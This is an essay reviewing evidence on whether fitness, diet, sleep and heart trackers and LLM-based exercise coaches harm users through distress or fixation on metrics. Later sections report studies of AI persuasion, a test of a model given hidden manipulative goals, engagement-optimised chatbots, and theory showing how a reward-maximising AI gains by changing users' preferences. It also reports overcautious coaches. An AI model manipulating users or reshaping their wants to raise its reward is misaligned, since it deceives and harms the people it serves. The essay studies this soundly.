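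Sleep trackers base their scores on measurements, but their errors on single nights are large enough that some users will be told they slept badly when they slept well. An AI coach that opens the day with a message about last night's sleep could also affect how they feel.

### Calorie counts

The main worry about calorie apps is that users will treat a rough daily budget as a strict rule. Going over it can prompt someone prone to an eating disorder to skip the next meal, exercise off the extra calories or vomit. *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (Eikey, 2021) reports interviews with 24 women who had eating disorders or symptoms of one. The women said the apps triggered and worsened their symptoms by focusing heavily on numbers, encouraging overuse and giving certain kinds of feedback.

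Logging can also change what people eat for reasons unrelated to health. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* (Wallace, Koebbel and Heath, 2025) describes users who switched from home cooking to ready meals because a packaged meal is quicker to enter. Others left "bad" foods out of their logs. In one study, 20 women agreed to track their food for a month, and participants also began tracking exercise and water without being asked.

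For *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps*, Honary, Bell and colleagues (2019) surveyed 95 young people, mostly men, and held two workshops with eight young women. Almost half of the survey respondents reported some negative experience. The researchers identified guilt, isolation caused by strict food and exercise routines, fear of the app's response to a missed target, and a feeling of being controlled by the app. But the women in the workshops mostly discussed invented characters, a method the researchers chose because the subject is sensitive, and two of the eight had trained to promote positive body image. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what young women think can happen than of what had happened to them.

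*Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Disordered eating includes severe dieting, bingeing and purging, as well as milder problems. In seven of the eight surveys that measured overall disordered eating, it was more common among people who tracked. Some of the differences were large. In an Australian survey of 1,357 people, those who had ever used a calorie app scored 0.94 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than those who hadn't.

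Researchers at an American eating disorder clinic asked 78 users of MyFitnessPal whether the app had contributed to their illness. According to Moody and colleagues, 83% said it had done so at least somewhat, while Wallace and colleagues put the share at almost three quarters. But patients can't easily tell whether an app caused their illness or gave them a convenient way to act on it, since counting calories was a common symptom of eating disorders before apps existed.

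Researchers have also randomly assigned people to use a tracker or go without. The table shows the three randomized trials in the review.

| Participants | Tracker | Compared with people not assigned one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 female students in Australia | Fitbit for 10 days | Less dieting and binge eating | Poor randomization |
| 192 female students in the United States | MyFitnessPal for a month | No difference in eating or exercise | Excluded women at high risk |
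| 250 adults in a weight-loss program in New Zealand | MyFitnessPal for 15 weeks, spread over a year | No difference in eating or exercise | Many dropouts, and little use of the app |

The American trial, Hahn and colleagues' *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (2021), is the most informative. It was the only one that Moody and colleagues judged large enough to detect a difference between its groups. Its result also went against the researchers' prediction, in the trial's registry entry (Veeva's *Tracking Our Lives Study*), that women who tracked their food would show a greater increase in eating disorder risk.

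The trial provides little evidence about the women clinicians worry about most. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which uses data from the same participants, reports that the researchers excluded anyone who had ever had an eating disorder diagnosis, scored high on a test of eating disorder risk, or tracked her diet in the past year. The remaining women may have been the least likely to react badly. The trial's estimates for specific behaviors were also imprecise. The odds of fasting were about half as high with the app, and the odds of binge eating were about 50% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a real increase or decrease in either behavior.

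Studies that followed people over time give mixed results. In an eight-week study of 68 female students using MyFitnessPal, frequent tracking at one point in the day predicted stronger intentions to restrict food later that day, but not the next day. The app may have had a brief effect, or women who had already decided to eat less may have started by logging more. In *Mobile Food Tracking Apps*, a study of a small group, the overall risk of disordered eating rose towards the end, while emotional eating declined. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, based on a 12-month trial, concludes that recording one's weight doesn't contribute to disordered eating if reminders are infrequent and unobtrusive.

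Apps can warn users when they eat too little, but Moody and colleagues cite research in which people found ways around such safeguards or took the warnings as encouragement. For someone who is trying to eat as little as possible, the warning confirms that she is succeeding.

### Exercise trackers

An activity target could similarly cause distress by making a rest day feel like a failure. In Moody and colleagues' review, all seven surveys on the subject linked trackers to some form of excessive or compulsive exercise. None of the four studies that gave people trackers or followed people using them found such a link.

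How people feel about tracking may matter more than whether they do it. In one survey of 321 British school pupils, compulsive exercise was linked to feeling obliged to monitor exercise, but not to monitoring itself. Another survey found that people who scored high for excessive exercise were more likely to use apps to manage their weight or plan their goals, but no more likely to use them to count steps.

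Athletes are a useful group to study because they have targets whether or not they wear a tracker. *Association between the use of fitness trackers, perfectionism, motivation and anxiety* (Huguet-López, Trujillo Barberá and López-Mora, 2026) compared 84 amateur athletes who used trackers with 36 who didn't. The athletes typically trained about five days a week, and triathlon was the most common sport. They answered questions about how anxious they felt before and during competition, on a scale from 1 to 4.

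| Median score | With a tracker | Without a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic anxiety (bodily signs such as tense muscles) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Worry | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Only the difference in concentration was statistically significant, and it favored the athletes with trackers. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few athletes in the second group, the comparison would miss a modest effect. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that somatic anxiety among tracker users in general could be from 0.5 standard deviations lower to 0.3 higher than among non-users. Some athletes may also have stopped wearing watches that made them miserable, which would put those athletes in the group without trackers.

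The questionnaire covered nerves in competition, so it would also have missed the German triathletes' complaints about how their watches rated ordinary training days. Huguet-López and colleagues cite a review of the drawbacks of health and fitness technology in which 42 of 65 articles reported reactions such as guilt, anxiety or frustration. That review was designed to find negative effects, so it can't show how often they occur.

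### Heart-rhythm alerts

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular and often rapid heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Many smartwatches can alert the wearer to a possible episode. An alert may get someone treated sooner, but a person who already knows she has the condition may start checking her pulse after every flutter. Each check gives her another chance to find something alarming.

*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman et al., 2024) reports on 172 patients with atrial fibrillation, whose average age was 73. The 83 who used wearables were more attentive to their symptoms, more preoccupied with them, and more concerned about their treatment than those who did not. One in five users reported feeling anxious and always contacting their doctor when they got an irregular-rhythm notification.

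The researchers also compared medical records over nine months, matching wearable users with similar patients who didn't use wearables. The wearable users had more heart tests and more ablations, procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to restore a normal rhythm. They were also more likely to phone or message their doctors.

UNC Health's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety. Could they adversely affect health?* (2024) described the study as the first to show that wearables "can significantly amplify anxiety" in these patients. The study can't show this because patients without a wearable receive no alerts, so the one in five who felt anxious have no comparison group. They also number only about 17 people. Healio (2024) reported that a fifth of those with wearables "had anxiety", without mentioning that they felt it in response to an alert.

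Patients with worse symptoms may also be more likely to buy a watch. An ablation requires a doctor's decision, so worry alone is unlikely to explain the higher ablation rate. Some patients may have bought a watch after the procedure to see whether the irregular rhythm came back. Matching can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. The illness itself may also cause distress. *Mental Health Across the Atrial Fibrillation Continuum* notes that anxiety may develop in the early stages of the illness, before diagnosis. Rosman and colleagues call for randomized studies to settle the question.

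Heart alerts differ from step counts and sleep scores because the wearer isn't trying to raise a number. Any harm they cause comes from constant checking rather than over-optimization. Extra checking is harder to call excessive when some alerts detect real problems.

### Do anxious people choose to track?

Self-selection can produce a strong link between apps and distress even if the apps do nothing. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are very worried about their weight, and that 60% of them use a calorie app, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose 30% of the worried people and 5% of the others have disordered eating, whether or not they use an app. Then about 16% of app users have disordered eating, compared with about 8% of non-users.

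| | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried about weight | 120 | 80 |
| Not very worried | 160 | 640 |
| People with disordered eating | 44 | 56 |
| Share with disordered eating | 16% | 8% |

Disordered eating could be twice as common among app users even if the app had no effect on anybody, because people who already worry about their weight may be more likely to use it. A survey could account for this by comparing people who were equally worried about their weight before they started tracking, but few surveys have that information. Of the 27 studies in Moody and colleagues' review, 17 measured tracking and distress only once, at the same time.

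There is some direct evidence that people with eating problems are more likely to track. In a Canadian study of 676 adults, those with an eating disorder diagnosis had 5.3 times the odds of having tracked their activity in the past year. Their odds of having tracked food were also higher, but that link was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. In an American weight-loss program, participants with more severe binge eating at the start recorded their weight and food more often, but not their activity.

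In Huguet-López and colleagues' comparison, however, the athletes without trackers were more perfectionist. Their median score for high personal standards was 3.40 on a five-point scale, against 2.60 for athletes with trackers, and they were also more concerned about making mistakes. The researchers suggest that perfectionists may avoid trackers because they dread seeing proof that they have missed a goal. Trackers might also give athletes a more realistic standard to judge themselves by. The sample was small and recruited through participants' own contacts, so it is hard to choose between these explanations, but the result is evidence against the idea that perfectionists are drawn to trackers.

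Self-selection probably explains much of the link between calorie apps and disordered eating, since the link appears in surveys but not in trials. It can't explain all the evidence on distress, because the people affected by false sleep scores didn't choose their scores. Self-selection and harm from tracking can also occur together, as when a woman downloads a calorie app because she is anxious about her weight and becomes more anxious by using it. Short trials that exclude anxious women can't detect this.

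### Who seems most vulnerable

The evidence that calorie apps pose a special risk is strongest for people with a current or past eating disorder. This evidence consists of patients' own accounts and the resemblance between what the apps encourage and the symptoms of the illness. None of the three randomized trials set out to recruit such people. Recording food isn't always harmful to them. Moody and colleagues note that some therapies for eating disorders use food diaries, though a diary has no instant feedback, game features or comparisons with other users.

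A person's reason for tracking also seems to matter. In the large Australian survey, people who used calorie apps to change their weight or shape scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than people who used them for health. A study that followed 138 young American adults found that disordered eating increased among those who used apps to manage their weight, but not among those who used them to eat healthily or be active. However, people who want to lose weight may be at higher risk with or without an app.

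The false-score experiments are good evidence that, for people with insomnia, a bad sleep score can make the day feel worse than a good one does. The experiments didn't include good sleepers, so people without insomnia may be just as suggestible. The evidence that perfectionists are especially vulnerable to tracking is weaker than their reputation suggests. In the eight-week study of students using MyFitnessPal, neither perfectionism nor existing eating disorder symptoms changed the link between tracking and restricting food.

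Most participants in research on food tracking are young women, so it is hard to say whether they are more vulnerable than other people. One survey in China linked apps to disordered eating in women but not in men, while an Australian survey of men found a strong link. The gap in research on adolescents is more worrying, because eating disorders often begin at that age. A study that followed 1,446 young people found that those who used diet or fitness apps in adolescence had more disordered eating as young adults. By contrast, 62 British pupils aged 14 and 15 were less dissatisfied with their bodies after five weeks with a Fitbit. That study had no comparison group, and five weeks is short for a habit that may last for years.

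## How a conversational coach turns a metric into advice

The trackers in most of these studies showed people a number and left them to decide what to do about it. An AI coach also recommends an action. It turns the number into a recommendation in several steps, and at each step it can omit the user's reason for exercising and use only what the sensors record. Conversation gives the user a chance to supply that reason again, because she can tell the coach things that no sensor measures.

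Bloom, an experimental app from Stanford University, is a useful example to study because its developers published the code and prompts. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the app works and how it performed in a randomized trial. The app's coach is a cartoon bee called Beebo, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The goal interview and the coach's memory

Beebo starts by asking about the user's motivations, long-term goals, past experience, obstacles and preferences. It then proposes a weekly plan, such as a moderate 20-minute walk at 8 a.m. on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

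If the woman by the canal told Beebo that she wanted to be fit enough to travel at seventy, the app would have more information about her underlying goal than any step counter does. But the plan turns that goal into three walks, and the app tracks how much of it she completes. A flower on her phone's lock screen grows with every 20% of the plan she completes and blooms at 100%. Bloom is designed to avoid generic targets such as daily steps, but plan completion is also a metric, and she could walk on a sore foot to make the flower bloom.

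After each conversation, the language model writes a dated summary, which the app includes in the prompt for every later conversation. Even for people who chatted daily, these summaries came to less than 3,500 tokens, or roughly 2,600 words. If the summary records that a user wants better health but omits that she loves the canal in the evening, the coach has no reason to recommend exercising there rather than on a treadmill.

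A summary of what a user tells the coach can preserve a fact but lose what it means to the user. Suppose a user mentions that her sister often joins her on walks and walks slowly. The coach should protect those walks if the summary lists her sister as a motivation, but it may suggest walking without her if the summary lists her as an obstacle.

### What the data summary leaves out

Other software usually condenses sensor data before a language model interprets it. An example in the prompts for *GPTCoach* (2024), the system that Bloom extends, reduces a month of exercise to 29 bike rides averaging 21 minutes and seven runs averaging 71 minutes. This summary shows that the runs were long, but not whether the rides were a commute or whether the runner was talking to a friend.

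Some coaches also turn the data into predictions. *SePA* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used records from 28 student athletes who wore Fitbits and rated their stress, soreness and injury risk three times a day. The software predicts each day's ratings from sensor data and adds them to the user's question before searching the web for advice. "How can I reduce soreness?" might become a search for strategies for a 21-year-old basketball player with "high soreness (74%)". If the software wrongly predicts high soreness, an athlete who feels fine gets advice meant for a sore one.

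For athletes whose data it hadn't seen, the general model predicted stress and injury risk less accurately than guessing the average every time. Predictions improved a lot once an athlete had rated herself for a couple of weeks, because her ratings supplied much of the information the sensors had missed. The personalized model then explained more than half the variation in stress and more than 40% of the variation in injury risk.

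A coach may also have the relevant data but use it poorly. *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,692 Reddit comments from the first six months of Strava's AI workout summaries. Runners complained that the feature called uphill runs slower than usual, although Strava had the elevation data. A mountain biker got the same feedback on every ride. Anyone who took this feedback seriously would have a reason to avoid hills.

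Strava's users couldn't explain the hill to the AI. The feedback button only let them rate a summary as very helpful, somewhat helpful, unhelpful or offensive. The feature did respond to workout titles, and some users tested it with absurd ones. One claimed to have ridden with Tom Cruise on a motorcycle, and the AI still called the pace slow.

People who post about a new feature on Reddit are probably more annoyed by it than most users. Even so, some comments were positive, and beginners and people with little social support sometimes liked the encouragement. One wrote, "No real humans comment on my activities, bot bro feels nice."

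### What the instructions cover

Developers also give the language model standing instructions, such as GPTCoach's "Always consider how this data relates to their broader life circumstances". This instruction is sensible, but it can help only if the model has information about the user's circumstances. It also leaves open what the model should recommend when those circumstances conflict with improving the metric.

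Beebo's instructions draw on motivational interviewing, a method in which counselors bring out people's own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do. Before writing each reply, the model picks a strategy, such as asking an open question or asking permission to give advice. An open question gives the user a chance to mention the canal or her sister.

A filter then checks each reply for five kinds of harm: risks of injury, harm related to body image or eating disorders, other mental health risks, encouragement of guilt as a motive, and inaccurate or out-of-scope advice. If the filter finds a problem, the model rewrites the reply. In a test on 100 examples from outside researchers, with labeling errors corrected, the filter caught about 97% of the harmful replies, and about 10% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Some users found the app overcautious. One complained that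 it told them to see a doctor whenever they mentioned feeling unwell.

The category on guilt is unusual because it concerns why someone exercises as well as whether the exercise is safe. But none of the five categories covers advice that improves a metric but harms something the user cares about more, so a suggestion to leave her sister at home would probably pass.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after it gave weight-loss advice to people on the charity's website. Advice to eat less may be reasonable for many people who want to lose weight, but it can encourage the symptoms of an eating disorder. Tessa failed to take account of who was asking, although the website itself was a strong clue about its users, even without data from a wearable or a long interview.

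### Messages and replies

A coach's unsolicited messages depend on what its software puts in the prompt. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) describes Alex, an AI exercise companion the researchers built for a trial at the University of Lausanne. Alex sent a message at 1 p.m. if there had been no conversation for 24 hours. The prompt for these messages contained the participant's username, the day, and progress towards daily and weekly step goals, so the model had little to write about except steps.

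The language model also made up a step count for Alex every hour, basing it on the participant's recent steps so that it would be challenging but not discouraging. Participants knew that Alex was an AI, but the app still invited them to compare their step counts with Alex's.

Messages can also draw attention away from the number. One Bloom user liked that Beebo asked how a workout went, rather than whether it happened or how long it lasted. A user could then tell the coach that a completed walk had been miserable.

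A coach that never starts a conversation may miss a drop in the user's motivation. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) follows one runner's preparation for a half marathon. The coach couldn't detect fading motivation unless the runner mentioned it, and the runner often didn't open the chat in weeks of low motivation.

Even when a coach asks, the user has to know what to tell it. In *Give and Take*, Loerakker, Stefanidi and colleagues (2025) had 36 people use WHOOP's coach for two weeks and found it more useful when people gave it enough context. According to Jörke and colleagues, common complaints in that study included generic answers and too much emphasis on performance. A person who walks for company may not think to tell the coach, because the reason is obvious to her.

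### "Ditch the dog"

In June 2026, TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* reported complaints about Google's coach. A Reddit user who walked a dog twice a day wrote that the coach had asked why the pace was so slow. The user explained that the dog stops to sniff and pee, and the coach said it understood, but it later asked whether the user could ditch the dog to speed up the walks. Another person reported that the coach had told them to ditch a toddler.

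If the first account is accurate, the user had told the coach about the dog. The coach apparently used the dog to explain the slow pace, then treated it as a problem to fix. Its advice doesn't seem to have allowed for the possibility that the user's goal was to walk the dog.

These are anecdotes, and nobody outside Google can say how often such advice appears. The coach's exact words are unavailable, so "ditch" may be the users' paraphrase of something milder, such as a suggestion to take some walks alone.

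One user complained that the coach "incessantly tells me to rest" and had probably suggested a day off every single day. TechRadar's suggestion that the coach is tuned too strongly towards fitness and efficiency doesn't easily explain this. A reviewer in Android Authority's *Fitbit's new health coach is worse than my mom* also got repeated advice to rest, as well as a message after a 13-minute stroll. When she explained that travel and anxiety were affecting her activity and sleep, the coach adjusted briefly and then went back to nagging.

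The coach may treat any unfavorable reading as a problem to correct, which would explain both complaints. It would then respond to a slow pace with advice to speed up and to poor sleep with advice to rest, regardless of what the user had said about either. This is only a guess about how the software behaves. Advice to rest may also be right even when it is annoying, and the reviewer had been sleeping badly.

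### How the plan changes

At the end of each week, Beebo reviews progress with the user and proposes a new plan. If she completed the old plan but still exercises less than recommended, it discusses a gentle increase. If she already exercises enough, it can suggest maintaining her current level or adding strength or flexibility exercises. If she missed some workouts, it asks about her motivation and what got in the way, and may suggest an easier plan.

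One user who finished everything in the first week wanted to add strength training, and Beebo suggested sticking with three days. She said this helped her realize she "didn't have to turn into a workout fanatic". Others wanted more pressure, including one who complained that Beebo accepted whatever he proposed and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that".

Software can also adjust its approach without discussing it with anybody. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm that chose which prewritten message each Fitbit user received and whether it arrived in the morning or afternoon. The algorithm learned from a reward:

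reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

If someone who usually took 5,000 steps took 5,500, the reward was 0.1, whether the extra 500 steps came from a pleasant detour or from laps of the kitchen. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and the algorithm received these ratings, but they weren't among the inputs that most influenced its choices.

### Coaches that seem human

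A coach that talks seems more like a person, which may change how people feel about its advice. *Friend or foe?* (Fronczek, Mende and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies of trackers, some presented as human-like and some not. People viewed the human-like trackers favorably at first, but less so as they used them. Over time, they also had less motivation to look after their health and took fewer steps than people using ordinary trackers.

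The researchers attribute this to lower perceived autonomy, the feeling of acting by one's own choice. A reminder from a device with a personality may feel more like an order from somebody else. Customizing the device by setting a personal goal or monitoring more health indicators reduced the harm. Surprisingly, extra indicators helped even though they add more numbers to think about. Perhaps people felt more in control or focused less on any single number.

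These studies tested human-like presentation, so they don't show what happens when a coach holds a real conversation. An AI coach that asks what the user wants could restore some of the autonomy that a human-like tracker takes away. By the end of the Bloom trial, ratings of how collaborative planning was had risen slightly among people with Beebo and fallen slightly among people without it. But a coach that asks and then ignores the answer might feel more controlling than a tracker that never asks.

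### The Bloom trial

Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 American adults to use Bloom with or without its language model for four weeks in 2025. All of them already wore an Apple Watch and had low to moderate activity levels. The 28 people without the language model still had weekly plans, the growing flower and reminders. They also gave written answers to the same questions about their goals, but the app didn't use those answers to personalize anything.

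| | With Beebo | Without the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Met the guideline of 150 active minutes a week before the trial | 31% | 41% |
| Met it during the trial | 74% | 71% |
| Change in belief that one's activity is good for one's health | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Change in satisfaction with one's activity | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Change in seeing exercise as enjoyable | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The last three rows show changes on five-point scales. Across both groups, people walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the trial. Some of that increase may have come from the season (the trial ran in May and June) or from taking part in a paid study. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem and shows no advantage in activity for Beebo. The estimated increase was 692 steps a day smaller with Beebo, but the true difference could plausibly range from about 1,500 fewer steps to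 150 more.

Beebo seems to have had more effect on attitudes, although the researchers didn't run significance tests on the surveys. They report greater enjoyment among people with Beebo, but the evidence comes mainly from interviews, and the gap on the enjoyment questionnaire was tiny. The interviews suggest that some people became less rigid about exercise. One came to see digging holes in the garden as real activity, and another said of a bad day, "It's fine because I have another day."

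This is encouraging but indirect evidence that a conversational coach can loosen people's attachment to numbers. Neither version of Bloom gave people a daily step target, and the trial didn't measure how much weight they gave to metrics. People with Beebo also spent 5.6 times as long in the app, perhaps because they enjoyed it more, found it more useful, or were coming to depend on it. Jörke and colleagues mention dependence as a risk of coaches that seem social.

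### Other trials

The Lausanne trial was longer and had less encouraging results. Researchers randomly assigned 280 people, recruited from a student pool, to exercise alone, with a human partner or with one of two versions of Alex. Everyone had a goal of 10,000 steps a day. The partnerships lasted three months, and the researchers kept counting steps for another three. People with a human partner walked more than people whose Alex looked like a cyborg, but no group differed significantly from those who exercised alone. Only 128 participants provided step data for the full six months, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

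*Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of 13 studies by Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), reports that human and AI partners also produced similar feelings of competence and connection. Only three of the studies measured activity objectively: the Bloom trial, the Lausanne trial, and an experiment with 66 adults by Sun and colleagues. In that experiment, a humorous chatbot increased people's steps compared with a serious chatbot or none, but did not affect their motivation. In the Bloom trial, attitudes shifted with no detectable difference in activity. A company that measures only steps could therefore miss both harm and benefit.

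Other trials have measured enjoyment or motivation, but they provide little evidence about lasting effects. *SherpaAI* (2026) found that people enjoyed an adaptive AI coach more than a static alternative, though the novelty may have worn off later. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) measured motivation to exercise at the start and end of 30 days, but only 28 people gave complete answers, and the paper treats that analysis as exploratory.

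Lee and colleagues' trial of the step-rewarded algorithm was far larger, with 13,463 Fitbit users enrolled and 7,711 in the main analysis. After two months, people who received the algorithm's messages had increased their daily steps by 210 more than people who received none, but the algorithm did not beat random messages by a statistically significant margin. Only 27% of the people in the main analysis completed the final questionnaire on their motivation and ability to exercise. Someone who walked more each week but enjoyed it less would have counted as a success.

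## Whether persuasive agents could intensify metric fixation

The algorithm in that trial could only choose among prewritten messages. An AI coach writes its own, answers objections and can talk with the same person every day. If developers rewarded it for users' steps, it might make people care more about steps than their health warrants, which is metric fixation. This argument has four premises:

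1. AI models can persuade people.
2. Developers reward coaches for higher metrics, better ratings or longer subscriptions.
3. Such rewards can favor a coach that changes what its users want.
4. The change would affect many users in the same direction.

There is strong evidence that AI models can persuade people. The other premises depend mostly on theory, simulations and inferences from how companies make money.

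### How well AI persuades people

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat in which a language model argued for it. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

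In the political experiments, models persuaded people better with facts than with psychological tactics. They shifted opinion by 10.6 points when told to provide information and by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving them information about the individual user added only 0.43 points. An AI coach's sensor data might therefore make it more persuasive mainly by giving it more facts to cite, such as a claim that a user slept 20 minutes longer after her last long walk, though many such facts will be noise. The methods that made models more persuasive in the experiments also made their claims less accurate.

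*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and replies of about 50 words, debaters who had practiced against it did equally well. An AI coach's short morning notification resembles this limited version more than the unrestricted one, which wrote almost 300 words at a time. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

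Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures.

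That is relevant to fitness coaching because people who sign up for a coach usually already want to exercise. Some of the tactics are also standard in coaching. Instructing the model to help people plan how they would act raised petition signing by 21.2 points, and having it build up from small commitments raised it by 20.6, compared with 16.2 for information about the issue. However, signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and the researchers name dieting as one of the harder behaviors that still need testing.

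One large study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), did cover health and money. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards one of two investment funds or one of two fictional supplements. People in the comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

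In the investment task, people who talked to the model were more likely to switch funds and to stake bonus money on their choice. The results for health were weaker. The model got more people to switch supplements than the cards did only when the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. With or without the instruction, the model did not significantly change whether people gave up bonus money to try the supplement.

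### From political opinions to step counts

Political opinions may be a poor guide to how attached someone becomes to a step count. A woman pacing her kitchen at 11:40 p.m. to reach her step goal might tell a researcher that the last 300 steps are pointless. A rating of her opinions could miss her fixation entirely, because the fixation is in her behavior. She also gets evidence from her own life that could counteract the coach's influence, such as a sore foot or a sister who has stopped inviting her to lunch. People rarely get such direct evidence about their views on national policy.

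On the other hand, the political experiments tested brief contact with a stranger, while a coach may send messages every day for years. Suppose each day's message makes a user care about her step count 0.1 points more on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of any effect survives a month. About 97% of it then survives each day, so the effects would build up towards:

0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.97) ≈ 3.3 points

No experiment of reasonable size could detect the effect of one such message, but the combined effect of many might matter. The 0.1 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the three-hundredth message works as well as the first, which seems doubtful because people mute apps. The effect would also fade if the messages stopped.

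### What developers reward

Academic researchers often publish the reward their software uses. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, for example, was rewarded for steps. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used satisfaction as part of a score for evaluating a coach. Seven students discussed their health data with the coach and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars.

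Ozolcer and Bae used these ratings to estimate how well the coach would have done under different rules, such as always using a tool like web search or never using one. They didn't retrain the language model on the ratings. The overall score combined the star ratings with whether the tool worked and a small engagement term that favored quick, clear replies. It didn't directly measure whether the advice improved anyone's health.

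Always using a tool had the best estimated score overall. But for students with low health literacy and high self-confidence, estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower than with no tools. With only seven students, that estimate may be meaningless. It still illustrates how a developer could raise an average score while making the coach worse for a minority, which might include users prone to fixation.

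Companies have a financial reason to care about retention. According to Fierce Healthcare, Oura told investors that data from wearing the ring improves its AI insights, which in turn increase engagement and retention. About 65% of Oura's monthly users use the product on a typical day, according to the5krunner's *Oura IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *Oura’s $924m loss is the price of buying back its own shares* puts the gross margin on memberships at 89%. At that margin, a member on the $69.99 annual plan earns Oura about $62 a year before overheads.

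These figures explain why Oura wants members to stay, but they don't show that it trains its coach, Advisor, to keep them. Retention doesn't measure fixation either, since the company earns the same $62 whether a member renews because the coach helped her sleep or because she can't face losing three years of scores. Rising metrics also have commercial value, since WHOOP uses them in its advertising.

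Developers can optimize a chatbot for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe doing so on Chai, a platform for social chatbots. They trained a second model on users' behavior to predict which replies would be engaging, and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai's users came to chat, so they may have wanted longer conversations, but someone who uses a coach to get fit has less reason to want them.

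### When changing the user pays off

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the system tries to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a reward function R_θ describes how a person evaluates what the system does. The symbol θ stands for her state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. A system that maximizes her evaluations as she makes them is maximizing:

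R_θ₀(first step) + R_θ₁(second step) + …

The system can increase this sum by doing what she likes or by changing what she likes.

Suppose a coach works with a woman for two days. Each day, it either asks about her walk or praises her step count. She starts out caring about the walk, but if the coach praises the count on the first day, she cares about the count on the second. The invented numbers in the table show how she would rate the coach out of 5.

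| What she cares about | Coach asks about the walk | Coach praises the count |
|---|---|---|
| The walk | 3 | 2 |
| The count | 1 | 5 |

If the coach asks about the walk on both days, its ratings total 3 + 3 = 6. If it praises the count on both days, they total 2 + 5 = 7, because the first day's praise makes her care about the count. Switching approaches on the second day gives a total of 5 or 3, depending on the order. The coach therefore gets the highest total by changing her preferences, even though this lowers its first-day rating. By her original preferences, the ratings for two days of praise would total only 2 + 2 = 4.

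A coach that planned only one day ahead would ask about the walk, since 3 is more than 2. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change the person if her average ratings would be higher afterwards. But short-term planning isn't a reliable safeguard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. Only a system that plans ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

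A coach designed to satisfy the user's original preferences would keep serving them even if she had changed her mind for good reasons, perhaps because she had discovered that she loved racing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious objectives permits influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no help from the system.

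The theory doesn't predict that a coach would increase fixation. In the two-day example, praise earns the coach more only because a woman who cares about the count rates it 5. If she rated it 3, praise would earn only 2 + 3 = 5, and the coach would do better by asking about the walk. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant makes a user worry less about her health. Alice asks the assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If it is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it learns that soothing her worries about health pleases her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

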